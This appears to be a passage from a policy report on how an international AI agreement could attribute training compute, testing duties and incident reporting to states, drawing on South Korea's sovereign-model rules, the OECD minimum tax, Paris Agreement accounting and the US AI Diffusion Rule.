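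Tracing origin further back makes the answer less clear. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the investigators also alleged that Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models. If they are right and distillation passes on nationality, some Chinese base models would be partly American, and so would products that American companies built on them. A pledge therefore has to specify how far back to trace origin. The simplest rule is to trace only weights, since a developer can usually document which weights it started from, whereas answers from other models are scattered through much of the public internet.

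### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea has tried the strictest version of an origin test. In August 2025, its government chose five teams to develop a national AI model, with public support for the winners. It dropped Naver Cloud in the first round because the company's model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns images into data a language model can process. Naver had scored well on performance and usability, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*.

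The science ministry accepted that teams could use open-source designs but wanted them to reset the weights and train again. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung called this "the minimum condition for independence". The ministry argued partly that a foreign owner might later change the license terms.

Naver replied that using a proven encoder was standard practice and that it had disclosed the choice in a technical report (KBS World, *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*). It also said it could replace the encoder with its own technology. Other critics doubted that the ministry would have objected to an American encoder. Naver neither appealed nor reapplied. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the startup Upstage went on to the next round (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The government expects to choose two finalists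 in February 2027 (Lee, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

The rule may make sense for a government that is paying for independence from foreign suppliers, but it would work badly in a pledge. If any foreign weights made a model foreign, South Korea would have no duty to test Naver's model, although Naver is a Korean company that trained most of it and decides whether to release it. Companies could also import a small component to keep a model out of their own government's count.

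### Which state should answer

An agreement could assign a modified model to the home state of its original developer, its modifier or its deployer (the company that offers it to users), or divide the duties among them. The table applies each option to Composer 2 and to a version of L's model whose safeguards an anonymous person has removed.

| Responsible state | Composer 2 | L's model without safeguards |
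|---|---|---|
| Original developer's | China | L |
| Modifier's | United States | Unknown |
| Deployer's | United States | N, if a company there offers it to users |
| Divided by foreseeability | China for the base, United States for Cursor's changes | L for testing before release, N for the service |

Regulating one original developer is easier than regulating thousands of modifiers. The original developer also makes the irreversible decision to release the weights, which it can't recall once others have copied them. But for Composer 2, this option would make China answerable for training that an American company did, and China would have no means of obtaining that company's records.

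When a modification is large, the modifier's home state is the better choice for attribution, because the modifier knows what it changed and which data it used. That state could require Cursor to test its Composer model before selling it. It could hardly require the same of every hobbyist, and many modifications are too small to justify trying.

The deployer's state is still the natural choice for incident reporting, and a deployer can withdraw the model from its service if something goes wrong. But the deployer may understand the model no better than a reseller does, and some people run models privately, without a deployer.

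The duties could be divided by foreseeability, with L responsible for changes that a careful developer could have predicted at release and M responsible for changes beyond that. The amount of computing used is only a rough guide to which changes are predictable. Removing safeguards takes little computing and is predictable, but a small amount of training on an unusual private dataset might add a dangerous ability that no one at the original company could have tested for.

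One objection is that L would discourage its developers from publishing weights if it remained answerable for whatever others did with them. Researchers and smaller companies would then lose models they can inspect and adapt, including many of the base models that Korean developers use. The congressional investigators say that the United States already lacks a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models. If American developers published less because of an agreement China hadn't joined, modifiers would probably turn to Chinese weights.

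A duty that ends at release would address most of this. L would make its developer test the model before publication, including a version without safeguards. If the developer tested properly and found no serious danger, L would have met its obligation even if somebody later caused harm in a way nobody had predicted. This is close to the due diligence standard in general international law. If the tests did find a serious danger, the rule would be meant to discourage publication. However, tests at release may miss abilities that better fine-tuning methods bring out two years later, and the victims would then bear the loss unless another duty applies.

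The division could read:

A developer's home state must ensure that, before publishing a model's weights, the developer tests the model for changes others could foreseeably make, including removing safeguards. The home state of whoever modifies the model is responsible for testing any other change that significantly increases the model's dangerous capabilities, however little computing the change takes. The home state of any company that offers the model to others is responsible for reporting incidents.

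The second sentence replaces the one-third criterion with one based on the modification's effect. The one-third threshold could remain as a backstop, so that a modifier that used more than a third of the original computing would have to test the model even if it expected no new danger.

The parties would also need to decide how much a model must contribute to harm before the harm counts as an incident. California's law excludes some cases from its definition of catastrophic risk, including harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute, and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form (ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). With similar exceptions, L and M wouldn't have to answer for every crime in which somebody used a chatbot.

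### When nobody can find the modifier

An anonymous user might remove the safeguards from L's model, upload the modified version and disappear. If someone then used that version in a cyberattack on N, the modifier's home state would be unknown and there might be no commercial deployer.

The host of the repository could remove the upload and give investigators its account records. The host's home state should therefore have a duty to make it do both, and to pass on a warning to other hosts. These steps would probably come too late to withdraw the model, because other accounts repackage and upload copies of the same weights, but they would still make it harder for casual users to find.

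L is the only state that investigators could reliably identify, and they would first have to work out which base model the attacker had used. The uploader may have left the tag blank, and Composer 2 shows that even a well-known company can omit its base. Original developers are better placed than most to recognize their own models, so L could require its developer to help identify the base and share the results of its release tests. This would demand much less of L than liability for the attack. L would be answerable for its developer's failure to test if the developer had skipped the tests.

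None of this compensates the victims. States created an international fund for oil pollution, financed by companies that receive oil by sea. It can pay for a spill from an unidentified tanker if the evidence shows that the oil came from a tanker. An AI agreement could create a similar fund, financed by developers above a compute threshold, whether or not they publish their weights. The fund could pay victims who show that a modified model played a substantial part in the harm. Spreading the cost would weaken the deterrent to open release, but careful developers would partly pay for harm caused by careless ones unless contributions depended on test results.

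## Combining the rules without gaps or double counting

No single attribution rule suits every duty, so an agreement may well need all three. The table shows each state's count, in units of 10^26 FLOP, if the parties apply all three rules to the example run without putting them in any order. The nationality rule uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, and the market rule divides the run by share of use.

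| State | Territory | Nationality | Market | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **6.0** |

Each column is correct on its own, but together they add up to 6×10^26 FLOP, three times the computing actually done. A's 2.0 under nationality repeats what C and D already counted, and the market column counts it a third time. A's own total is larger than the entire run because A counts all of it as the parent company's home state, then counts a fifth of it again for its users. If B also counted the run because the subsidiary there signed the contracts, the total would rise to 8×10^26.

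Compute can also be undercounted. If each host applies the threshold only to its own share of the run, D's 0.8×10^26 goes unreported and the territorial total drops to 1.2×10^26. The rest of this section therefore applies the threshold to the whole run.

### When overlap does harm

Duplicate tests can be useful because one team may find a danger that the other missed. Duplicate reports are harmless if both carry the same run number, because anyone counting the reports can discard one.

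Overlap is a bigger problem under a limit. If A and C each have an allowance of 3×10^26 FLOP and both count the example run against it in full, they have 2×10^26 left between them, instead of the 4×10^26 they would have if the run were counted once.

Double credit has the reverse effect. If the developer cancels the run and A and C both claim to have avoided 2×10^26 FLOP, the parties appear to have given up twice as much training as they really have. States would probably complain about a double charge but have little reason to mention a double credit.

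### A fixed order of claims

The global minimum tax deals with a similar overlap. It aims to make large multinational companies pay at least 15% on their profits in each country, after an allowance for local staff and physical assets. When a company pays less, several countries could claim the difference. OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) gives the order:

1. The country where the company made the profit can collect the missing tax.
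2. If it doesn't, the ultimate parent's country can.
3. If the parent's country hasn't adopted the rule, the claim passes down the chain of ownership to the next company whose country has.
4. If none of them can collect, other participating countries divide the claim according to the company's staff and physical assets in each.

In the handbook's example, a company makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 10%. The allowance for staff and assets is 25, so the missing tax is 5% of 75, or 3.75. The company owes 3.75 whichever country collects it, because each claimant has to take account of what earlier ones collected. A country therefore can't attract the company by giving up its own claim.

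Two other features would be useful in an AI agreement. First, the tax applies only to groups with revenue of at least €750 million, and governments apply that threshold to the whole group before they divide anything by country. Second, countries don't have to adopt the tax, but the members of the framework that negotiated it accept that others may apply it in the agreed order, so the order can work before every country has adopted the tax.

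A country that comes first in the tax order gains revenue, while a state that comes first under an AI pledge takes on work or loses part of its allowance. Some states would therefore fail to act on purpose if doing so passed the whole burden to another state. Timing also matters more for AI, because a government can collect a tax after the year has ended but can't stop a training run that has finished.

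A recent change to the tax shows how an ordered set of rules can lose some of its later steps. In January 2026 the framework's 147 members agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the arrangement exempts groups with an American parent from the parent-country and backstop taxes, on the ground that American law already taxes their profits robustly. Other countries can qualify, but only the United States had done so when the OECD announced the package, according to the accounting firm RSM (2026).

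The country where the profit arises can still collect first, as MHA's *Pillar Two* (2026) notes. But if it doesn't collect the 3.75 from an American group, no other country can under these rules, and the outcome depends on American law. In March, officials were still working out what happens when companies move in and out of the arrangement (Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Working on Continuity Guidance for ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal* (2026)).

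A similar exemption for developers based in A would leave only C and D responsible for the example run. If C were also outside the agreement, 60% of the computing would count towards no party's pledge. The other parties might still accept this to keep A in the agreement, especially if most frontier developers were based there. They should then insist that A keep the same records as everyone else. They should also set a date for reviewing the exemption, as in the tax package, which has a review due by 2029.

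### Matching entries

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. To prevent both countries from claiming the same cut, they make corresponding adjustments. The seller adds the amount to its emissions account and the buyer subtracts it.

Suppose the seller emits 100 tonnes, the buyer emits 80, and the buyer pays the seller for 10 tonnes of emission cuts. The seller's adjusted figure is 110 and the buyer's is 70, so the total is still 180. If only the buyer adjusts, the total is 170, ten tonnes less than the two countries emitted.

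An AI agreement could use the same method to move a charge from the host states to the developer's home state. The figures are again in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Entry | A | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on the state's territory | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Adjustment | +2.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Charge to the state's allowance | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

C and D keep their territorial records, which inspectors need, without losing any of their allowances. The adjustments must add up to zero. If C subtracted its 1.2 before A had added it, that part of the run would be missing from the accounts, so C should subtract only after A has confirmed its entry.

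This does not work if C is outside the agreement, because C has no account to adjust. A must therefore add the 1.2 whether or not anyone subtracts it.

### Limits that join territory and nationality

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, combined the two in a single limit, although it never operated. The Biden administration wanted to avoid offshoring the technology, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rule would have let approved companies build data centers in many countries without a license for each shipment of chips, provided they kept most of their computing power in certain places. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets these limits for companies with the widest approval:

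- At most 25% of a company's AI computing power could be outside a list of 19 places, made up of the United States and 18 partners.
- At most 7% could be in any one country off the list.
- A company headquartered in the United States could have at most 50% outside the United States.

An American company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries off the list, but no more than 70,000 in each, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place all 250,000. The total included chips owned by the company's parents and subsidiaries, so ownership determined which chips counted toward these territorial limits.

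The rule also barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models "in whole or in part" outside the listed places without permission. If C had been off the list, an approved company would have needed permission to do even a small part of such a model's training there.

It also addressed double counting. Most countries off the list had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies approved for a single country had separate allowances there, which did not count towards the country's allocation. An AI agreement with limits for both companies and countries would need a similar provision.

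Limits set as shares have drawbacks for a pledge. They don't cap the total, since a company that doubles its capacity at home may also double it abroad. These shares covered only chips that a company owned, so they would not have limited a developer that rented all its chips. The 50% limit also applied only on two reporting dates a year, 1 February and 1 August, so a 77-day run could start and finish between them.

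The list of places also caused political trouble. It included only 10 of the EU's 27 members, and the European Commission complained that the rule would have downgraded countries to "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before companies had to comply. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the approval scheme that contained the shares, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limits are useful as a drafting model, but nobody knows how companies would have responded to them.

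### Building the combined rule

A combined rule can use an order of priority like the minimum tax's and accounting rules like the Paris Agreement's. It should assign each duty to the state with the most direct control and name a substitute in case that state is outside the agreement or fails to act.

| Duty | Responsible state | Substitute | In the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training within an allowance | Developer's home state | Host states, each for its own share | A, or else C and D |
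| Inspect the machines | Host state | Home state, using company records | C and D, or else A |
| Test the model before release | Home state | Host state where training began | A, or else C |
| Report an incident | State where the model was in use | Home state | Often F, or else A |

The ultimate parent's headquarters and the genuine-link test determine the home state. The last column assumes training began in C. Using the place where training began is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could choose where to start, but the answer is clear and doesn't change if the developer later moves work between sites.

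A substitute needs to take over while it can still act. If C learned only at release that A had failed to arrange tests, the weights might already be elsewhere. A should therefore have to file a test plan before the run has used half of its planned computing, which happens around day 38 of 77. If A misses the deadline, C becomes responsible and can suspend the run until the developer agrees to tests.

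The allowance needs a stricter rule and should pass to the hosts only if the home state is outside the agreement. If home state A is a party but neglects its duties, the run still counts against A's allowance, so A gains nothing from the neglect.

Every other party only reports what it knows. B supplies the rental contracts, E obtains the operator's record of chip use, and F reports when the model goes on sale there. F can still require its own tests under domestic law, but those tests don't change the count.

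### The example run with C outside the agreement

The table compares three cases, again in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| | All states are parties | C is outside | A is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge to allowances | A: 2.0 | A: 2.0 | C: 1.2, D: 0.8 |
| Responsible for testing | A | A | C |
| Computing open to inspection by a party | 100% | 40% | 100% |

When every state is a party, the order reduces the 6.0 in the first table to 2.0. The total stays at 2.0 when C leaves, because A's charge doesn't depend on where its company trains. But no party can then inspect the data center that does 60% of the work. A and E can still demand records from the developer and the operator, although C's law might stop the operator from handing them over.

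A could also lose some of its allowance for computing that nobody can inspect. The figure of 1.2×10^26 FLOP assumes 40% utilization. If the agreement assumed that uninspected chips ran at full speed, C's 20,000 chips would count as 3.0×10^26 FLOP:

20,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 6.65×10^6 ≈ 3.0×10^26

A's charge would rise from 2.0×10^26 to 3.8×10^26 and stay there until the developer produced logs that an inspector accepted. This deliberately overstates the size of the run, but it gives A a reason to steer its developers towards hosts that allow inspections.

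If A and C were both outside the agreement, D would count its 0.8, and the other 1.2 would not count towards any party's pledge. A rule copied from the third step of the minimum tax would assign the whole run to B, the home state of the next company in the chain. This would leave nothing uncounted, and B could order the subsidiary based there to end the rental contracts. But the group could avoid this by signing the contracts through a subsidiary in another state outside the agreement. D is the more reliable substitute because it can at least refuse to host its part of the run.

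### Model wording

The following draft of the combined rule is original, not taken from a treaty or a published proposal. The agreement would define "home state", "training run" and the threshold elsewhere.

> Before a training run above the threshold begins, the developer must obtain a run number from its home state. If the home state is not a party, the developer must obtain the number from the party where training will begin or, if training will begin outside the parties' territory, from any party that will host part of the run. No party may allow such a run on its territory without a run number, and each host party must inspect the machines on its territory and record the computing they perform. The whole run counts once, against the home state's allowance, even if the home state fails to carry out its duties. If the home state is not a party, each host party counts the computing on its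 own territory. The state that issues the run number must ensure that the developer tests the model before release. If that state has not filed a test plan by the midpoint of the run, this duty passes to the host party where training began or, if training began outside the parties' territory, to the host party with the largest remaining share. Any other party that holds records of the run must provide them on request, and every party may see the test results.

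The last sentence of paragraph 4 still lets a developer influence which state takes over by moving work between sites. That seems acceptable for a last resort, since every party has to apply the same testing standard. If no host state is a party either, the agreement could require testing by the first party where the developer wants to sell the model.

The wording leaves out incidents, which need a separate article because they can happen long after training and involve companies that had no part in the training.

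### The reporting form

The parties could keep one form for each run. The issuing state would fill in the first part, and other states would add their records under the same number.

| Record | Who holds it? | Could another party check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Run number and planned FLOP | Issuing state and developer | The number, but not the planned size |
| Site log of chips, hours and tokens | Operator and developer | The number of chips, roughly |
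| Customer identity | Operator, or its tenant if the tenant resells capacity | Only with help from a state that can demand the records |
| Ultimate parent | Developer, its auditors and company registers | Usually, from published accounts |
| Release notice | Developer | Yes for a public release, but not for internal use |

The form could define the ultimate parent as the minimum tax does, as the company that has to include all the others in its consolidated accounts. The OECD handbook favors this test because it relies on existing accounting practice. Auditors already check those accounts, though a privately owned group may not publish them.

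The Diffusion Rule would have required similar records. According to AGORA's copy, approved companies would have reported their chips twice a year and kept records for five years. Companies approved for only one country would also have listed their customers and shown that they could tell whether chips had left the country. The rule suggested measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within one millisecond of the server's signal can be no more than about 100 km away. This measurement gives a chip's approximate location but does not show what the chip is computing.

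The parties can also compare the home states' entries with the hosts':

total charged to allowances = computing in member states + computing by members' developers elsewhere

With C outside, the example run gives 2.0 = 0.8 + 1.2, before adding any extra amount for uninspected chips. If D's log showed 1.1 instead of 0.8, the two sides would differ by 0.3, and inspectors would know which run to examine. A run that both the home state and the host have left out would not show up in the comparison.

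Rival governments would want stronger evidence than each other's forms. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In the scheme they describe, states would install specialized verification hardware in data centers. They would also build a data center that all of them had checked, and use it to run calculations on confidential records. For the example run, this shared data center might add the logs from C and D and reveal only whether the total exceeded the threshold.

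That estimate allows for governments that want to keep their own uses of AI secret, but assumes they make the investment. A reporting pledge could start sooner, because the form would be useful even if some figures were unverified declarations. Rivals would find a tight limit harder to sustain without better checks, because a state that understated its training could gain an advantage before the others found out.

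## Which states gain and lose under each rule

Governments will judge an attribution rule partly by how much development it assigns to them. Public data allow a rough comparison between the United States and China under most of the rules. For other states, the data cover one or two rules at best, so estimates of their likely positions have to rely on individual projects.

### The comparative figures

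A dash in the table means that no comparable figure is available, not that the share is zero.

| State | Territory: computing power since 2022 (large clusters in May 2025) | Nationality: AI chips owned, end of 2025 | Nationality: notable models, 2025 | Market: Claude use, August 2025 | Market: AI users, early 2026 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% (about 75%) | Over 70% | 50 of 95 | 21.6% | 7% |
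| China | About 10% (15%) | Just over 5% | 30 of 95 | Not offered | – |
| European Union | – | – | 1 of 95 | – | At least 9% |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 1 of 95 | – | 2% |
| Emirates | – | – | – | – | 0.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | – | – | – | – | 0.3% |
| India | – | – | – | 7.2% | – |

The main territorial figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, whose October 2026 estimate is based on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The figures in brackets are older and cover only the large clusters that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued. Epoch AI published the May 2025 shares.

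For American ownership, Epoch AI counts only the chips of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the true American share is higher. Epoch AI also leaves out chips smuggled into China. The model counts are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which links a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

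The last column combines adoption rates with population:

share of users = adoption rate × working-age population ÷ users worldwide

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people, or about 940 million, used generative AI in that quarter. The rate was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates have only about 9 million people of working age. The 12 EU members among Microsoft's top 25 countries together have about 86 million users. Microsoft bases these rates on data from its own products and adjusts them for differences between countries, so small gaps between the rates mean little.

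There are no figures for Saudi Arabia, which plans to be a major host, or for Malaysia, which already is one. Malaysia's negotiators would have to discuss a territorial rule without knowing what share of frontier AI development it would attribute to their country.

### How the counts move

The American share of chips is about the same by territory as by ownership. The two counts include some different chips, since American companies own some abroad and foreign companies own some in the United States. But Washington has little reason to prefer either rule based on the total, so its choice will probably depend on which one gives it more control.

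China's count rises if it includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rented power is a share s of all the computing power they can use, including it increases the count by s ÷ (1 − s). ChinaTalk estimated in November that this share was a fifth, which would increase China's count by 25%, from 10% to 12.5%. For large clusters it estimated a share of one third, which would increase the count by 50%, to 15%.

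The ownership figure changes more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Assuming a world total of 20 million, the median would raise China's share from about 5% to 8%. Adding the roughly 900,000 that Chinese companies were renting in spring 2026 would raise it to about 13%.

Malaysia gains under the territorial rule. Johor added about 650,000 H100-equivalents at Chinese-linked sites between January and October, assuming its share of this year's growth at such sites in Malaysia and Indonesia matched its share of their existing capacity. All training on those chips counts as Malaysian under the territorial rule, but none of the training that Chinese developers do there does under the nationality rule. Thailand may already have had a similar case. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American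 policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

How much the Emirates would gain under a territorial rule rather than a nationality rule depends on who uses the new campus. A territorial rule would attribute all training there to the Emirates, while a nationality rule would attribute only training by G42 or another Emirati developer. The campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the full first gigawatt could power about a million.

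The EU's position improves most clearly under the market rule. Its members have one of the 95 notable models but more AI users than the United States. India's position is less certain. Anthropic put India's share of Claude use at 5.8% in November 2025, down from 7.2% in August, but Claude is only one product. If people in India used AI at Microsoft's average rate for the Global South, 15.4%, India would have about 150 million users. That would be 16% of the world total and more than twice as many as in the United States.

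The United Kingdom's count depends most on how the nationality test is worded. Google released 12 of the notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work as Google's. If all 12 came from DeepMind and an agreement assigned models by the laboratory's headquarters, the British count could rise from 1 to 13 and the American count could fall to 38.

### When a larger count helps

If a cap gives each state a fixed allowance, having more AI development attributed to it hurts a state because it uses up its allowance sooner. If allowances are instead proportional to past activity, having more development attributed to it in the base period helps a state. A larger attributed amount would also help if a state's votes depended on it.

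The table shows which rule would probably suit each government in the two cases. These are inferences from the figures and projects above, not positions the governments have announced.

| State | Fixed allowance: smallest count | Past activity or votes: largest count |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Market | Territory or nationality |
| China | Territory, because it omits rentals abroad | Nationality, measured by models |
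| European Union | Nationality | Market |
| United Kingdom | Nationality of the ultimate parent | Nationality of the laboratory |
| Emirates | Nationality, if foreign tenants do most of the training | Territory, once the campus is in use |
| Saudi Arabia | Unclear, because Humain's runs at home would be Saudi under both territory and nationality | Territory, if foreign tenants also train there |
| Malaysia | Nationality | Territory |
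| Singapore | Market | Nationality, if developers move there |
| India | Territory or nationality, probably | Market |

China's preference also depends on the unit used to weight votes. China had nearly a third of the notable models but a much smaller share of the computing power, so it would do well if votes were weighted by the number of models and badly if they were weighted by FLOP.

A government could try to have its allowance set under one rule and its use measured under another. Suppose Chinese developers use 10 units of computing for training in China and 3 in Malaysia, where no other training takes place.

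| Rule for setting allowances | Rule for counting use | China's spare allowance | Malaysia's spare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Territory | 0 | 0 |
| Nationality | Nationality | 0 | 0 |
| Territory | Nationality | −3 | +3 |
| Nationality | Territory | +3 | −3 |

In the third row, Malaysia receives an allowance for training that counts against China, and could sell it to China if the agreement allowed trading. In the fourth row, China keeps an allowance for the same training, but the training counts against Malaysia, which then has to obtain an allowance. An agreement should therefore use the same rule to allocate allowances and to count training against them, or openly state that it transfers allowances between states.

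Votes can follow more than one rule. The council of the International Maritime Organization reserves some seats for the main providers of shipping and others for countries with a large interest in seaborne trade. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for host, home and market states. Malaysia, China and India could then each have a route to a seat, even if they didn't agree on which rule best measures importance.

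### Bargaining positions

**Host states** have reason to want AI investment without being held responsible for the companies they host. Several have openly said they want the investment. In November 2026 the Emirates and Singapore joined the United States, the United Kingdom, India and five other countries in a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA (2026), the declaration is meant to protect private investment, and the signatories agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia did not sign. That host states want to avoid responsibility is mostly inference, though Saudi Arabia's draft hub law gives it some support, since it would let foreign customers operate under their own law.

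Hosts may have more influence than their size suggests. ITPro reports that Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, compared them to oil producers because they control access to something other countries need. The comparison seems weaker for a host that depends on American export licenses for its chips.

**Home states** have reason to want control over their companies abroad without admitting foreign inspectors at home. American policy clearly reflects the desire for control abroad. Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department now claims an authority over rented computing that its lawyers denied it had in the mid-2000s. China showed a similar interest in keeping control after a company moves when it ordered the Manus sale undone. Neither government has published a position on inspections under an AI pledge, so their reluctance to admit inspectors is inferred from how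 closely both guard the technology.

Beijing has also objected to being left out. Asked about the supply-chain declaration, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA. That position would be hard to reconcile with joining an agreement after American allies had set its attribution rule.

**States that mainly import AI** want influence over models they didn't build. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a stronger position in international rules and standards among the main arguments governments make for AI sovereignty. The EU states this aim most openly and already pursues it through access to its market. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but its data center policy also calls for building more data centers at home, as Richardson and colleagues note. If that policy succeeds, India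 will become a larger host, and its government may be less comfortable with a territorial rule under a cap.

### Fairness between states

A territorial rule could make a small host state responsible for a foreign company's largest training runs. Malaysia, for example, would have to pay inspectors and answer for mistakes, while the developer took the finished model abroad. But Malaysia chose to host the data centers and benefits from the investment. It seems fair to ask it to inspect machines on its own territory if the developer pays a fee that covers the cost, but much less fair to hold it responsible for a model whose weights it has never seen.

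The combined rule mostly preserves this distinction as long as the home state is a party. But if China stayed out, Malaysia would take on both the charge and the testing duty for Chinese runs in Johor. Malaysia would therefore have good reason to join only if China did, or to insist on a separate allowance for runs by developers from outside the agreement.

An allowance based on past activity puts late developers at a disadvantage because it gives the most to states that have already done the most AI training. Developing countries would probably compare it to a climate agreement that rewarded the largest polluters. Epoch AI found that the five American companies' share of the world's AI computing power grew from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so using the later date as the base would give American developers more.

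China could add that its share is low partly because of American export controls, so an allowance based on that share would make the controls' effect permanent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which leaves China little chance of catching up soon with its own chips. American negotiators would probably reply that the controls exist to preserve the American lead and that they see no reason to negotiate it away.

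Dividing a run among states by use would disadvantage India in another way. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) reports that India ranked 98th of 116 countries on Anthropic's usage index, with a score of 0.28. A score of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use matches its share of the working-age population. India's total use is therefore large because it has many people, although each uses Claude relatively little. An equal allowance for every state would penalise India for its large population. Allowances based on population would avoid this, much as dividing emissions by population changed India's rank in the carbon accounts.

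The parties could instead set aside part of the total for newcomers. If they reserved 10% and divided the rest by current territorial shares, the United States would get 64.8% instead of 72% and China 9% instead of 10%. However, a reserve might support new frontier developers in countries that have none, which would add companies to supervise. Runs below the 10^26 FLOP threshold are already outside the agreement, so the parties could delay the reserve until a newcomer plans a run above it.

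### What governments and companies would try to move

Attribution rules create incentives for governments as well as companies. If a future agreement were expected to set allowances by territory, states would want to fill data centers before the base date. Global AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A state with 10% of the total that merely doubled its capacity in a year would drop to about 6%:

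10% × 2 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 6.1%

Using a base date before negotiations begin would remove this incentive, but the data would be older. Once the cap was in force, a host close to its limit would have the opposite incentive and might turn foreign tenants away. They could then move to a host with spare allowance, which may be harmless, or to one outside the agreement, where the machines would not be inspected.

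Under a nationality rule, governments hoping for a larger quota would compete for headquarters, and Singapore would be well placed to gain. Under a fixed allowance, governments might instead be glad to see a large developer leave. The link test and exit rule make such moves harder, but a government could still quietly encourage a move a year in advance.

A market rule would encourage governments to influence their measured use. If votes depended on the number of users, a state could buy everyone a chatbot subscription, which would cost far less than building data centers and wouldn't require anyone to use the service much. Under a cap, the same state would prefer to measure use by computing power, because occasional users would then hardly count. Here too, the same measure should apply to both votes and charges.

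### How far the ranking depends on the data

The United States ranks first on most measures of computing power and models, though one well-known count does not put it first. The order of the states below it depends heavily on what researchers count.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power since 2022, from customs data | United States, 72% | China, about 10% | Not given |
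| Cloud regions with AI chips, Oxford census | European Union, 27 | United States, 26 | China, 22 |
| Notable models, 2025 | United States, 50 | China, 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| Share of working-age people using AI | Emirates, 70.1% | Singapore, 63.4% | Norway, 48.6% |

The EU comes first in the Oxford census because the census counts regions rather than chips. If an agreement allocated votes by number of sites, a state could easily gain votes by splitting one data center into several.

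Estimates of China's territorial share differ, from 15% in the May 2025 cluster data to about 10% in the customs data. That gap is as large as the effect of adding rented computing at the higher estimate. Some of the difference may reflect real change, because American companies were building very quickly, but the methods also differ. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because so little of the country's infrastructure is publicly documented.

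Customs records can also be unreliable. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on Malaysia's records could count more than $3 billion of servers as still in Malaysia when they had already gone to China. Malaysia might then be held responsible for training on chips it no longer had.

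Chip ownership is also an imperfect measure for a rule about developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. This hardly affects the American total when the developer and the cloud company are both American, but it hides foreign tenants like those in Johor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use directly, but so far only for five leading developers.

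Countries' ranking by share of use can change within a few months. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) shows Brazil, Japan and South Korea tied behind the United States and India in the 2025 data, with 3.7% each. Anthropic's January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) placed the United Kingdom in the top five and Brazil outside it. China is even harder to rank because Microsoft's coverage of parts of the country is limited (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

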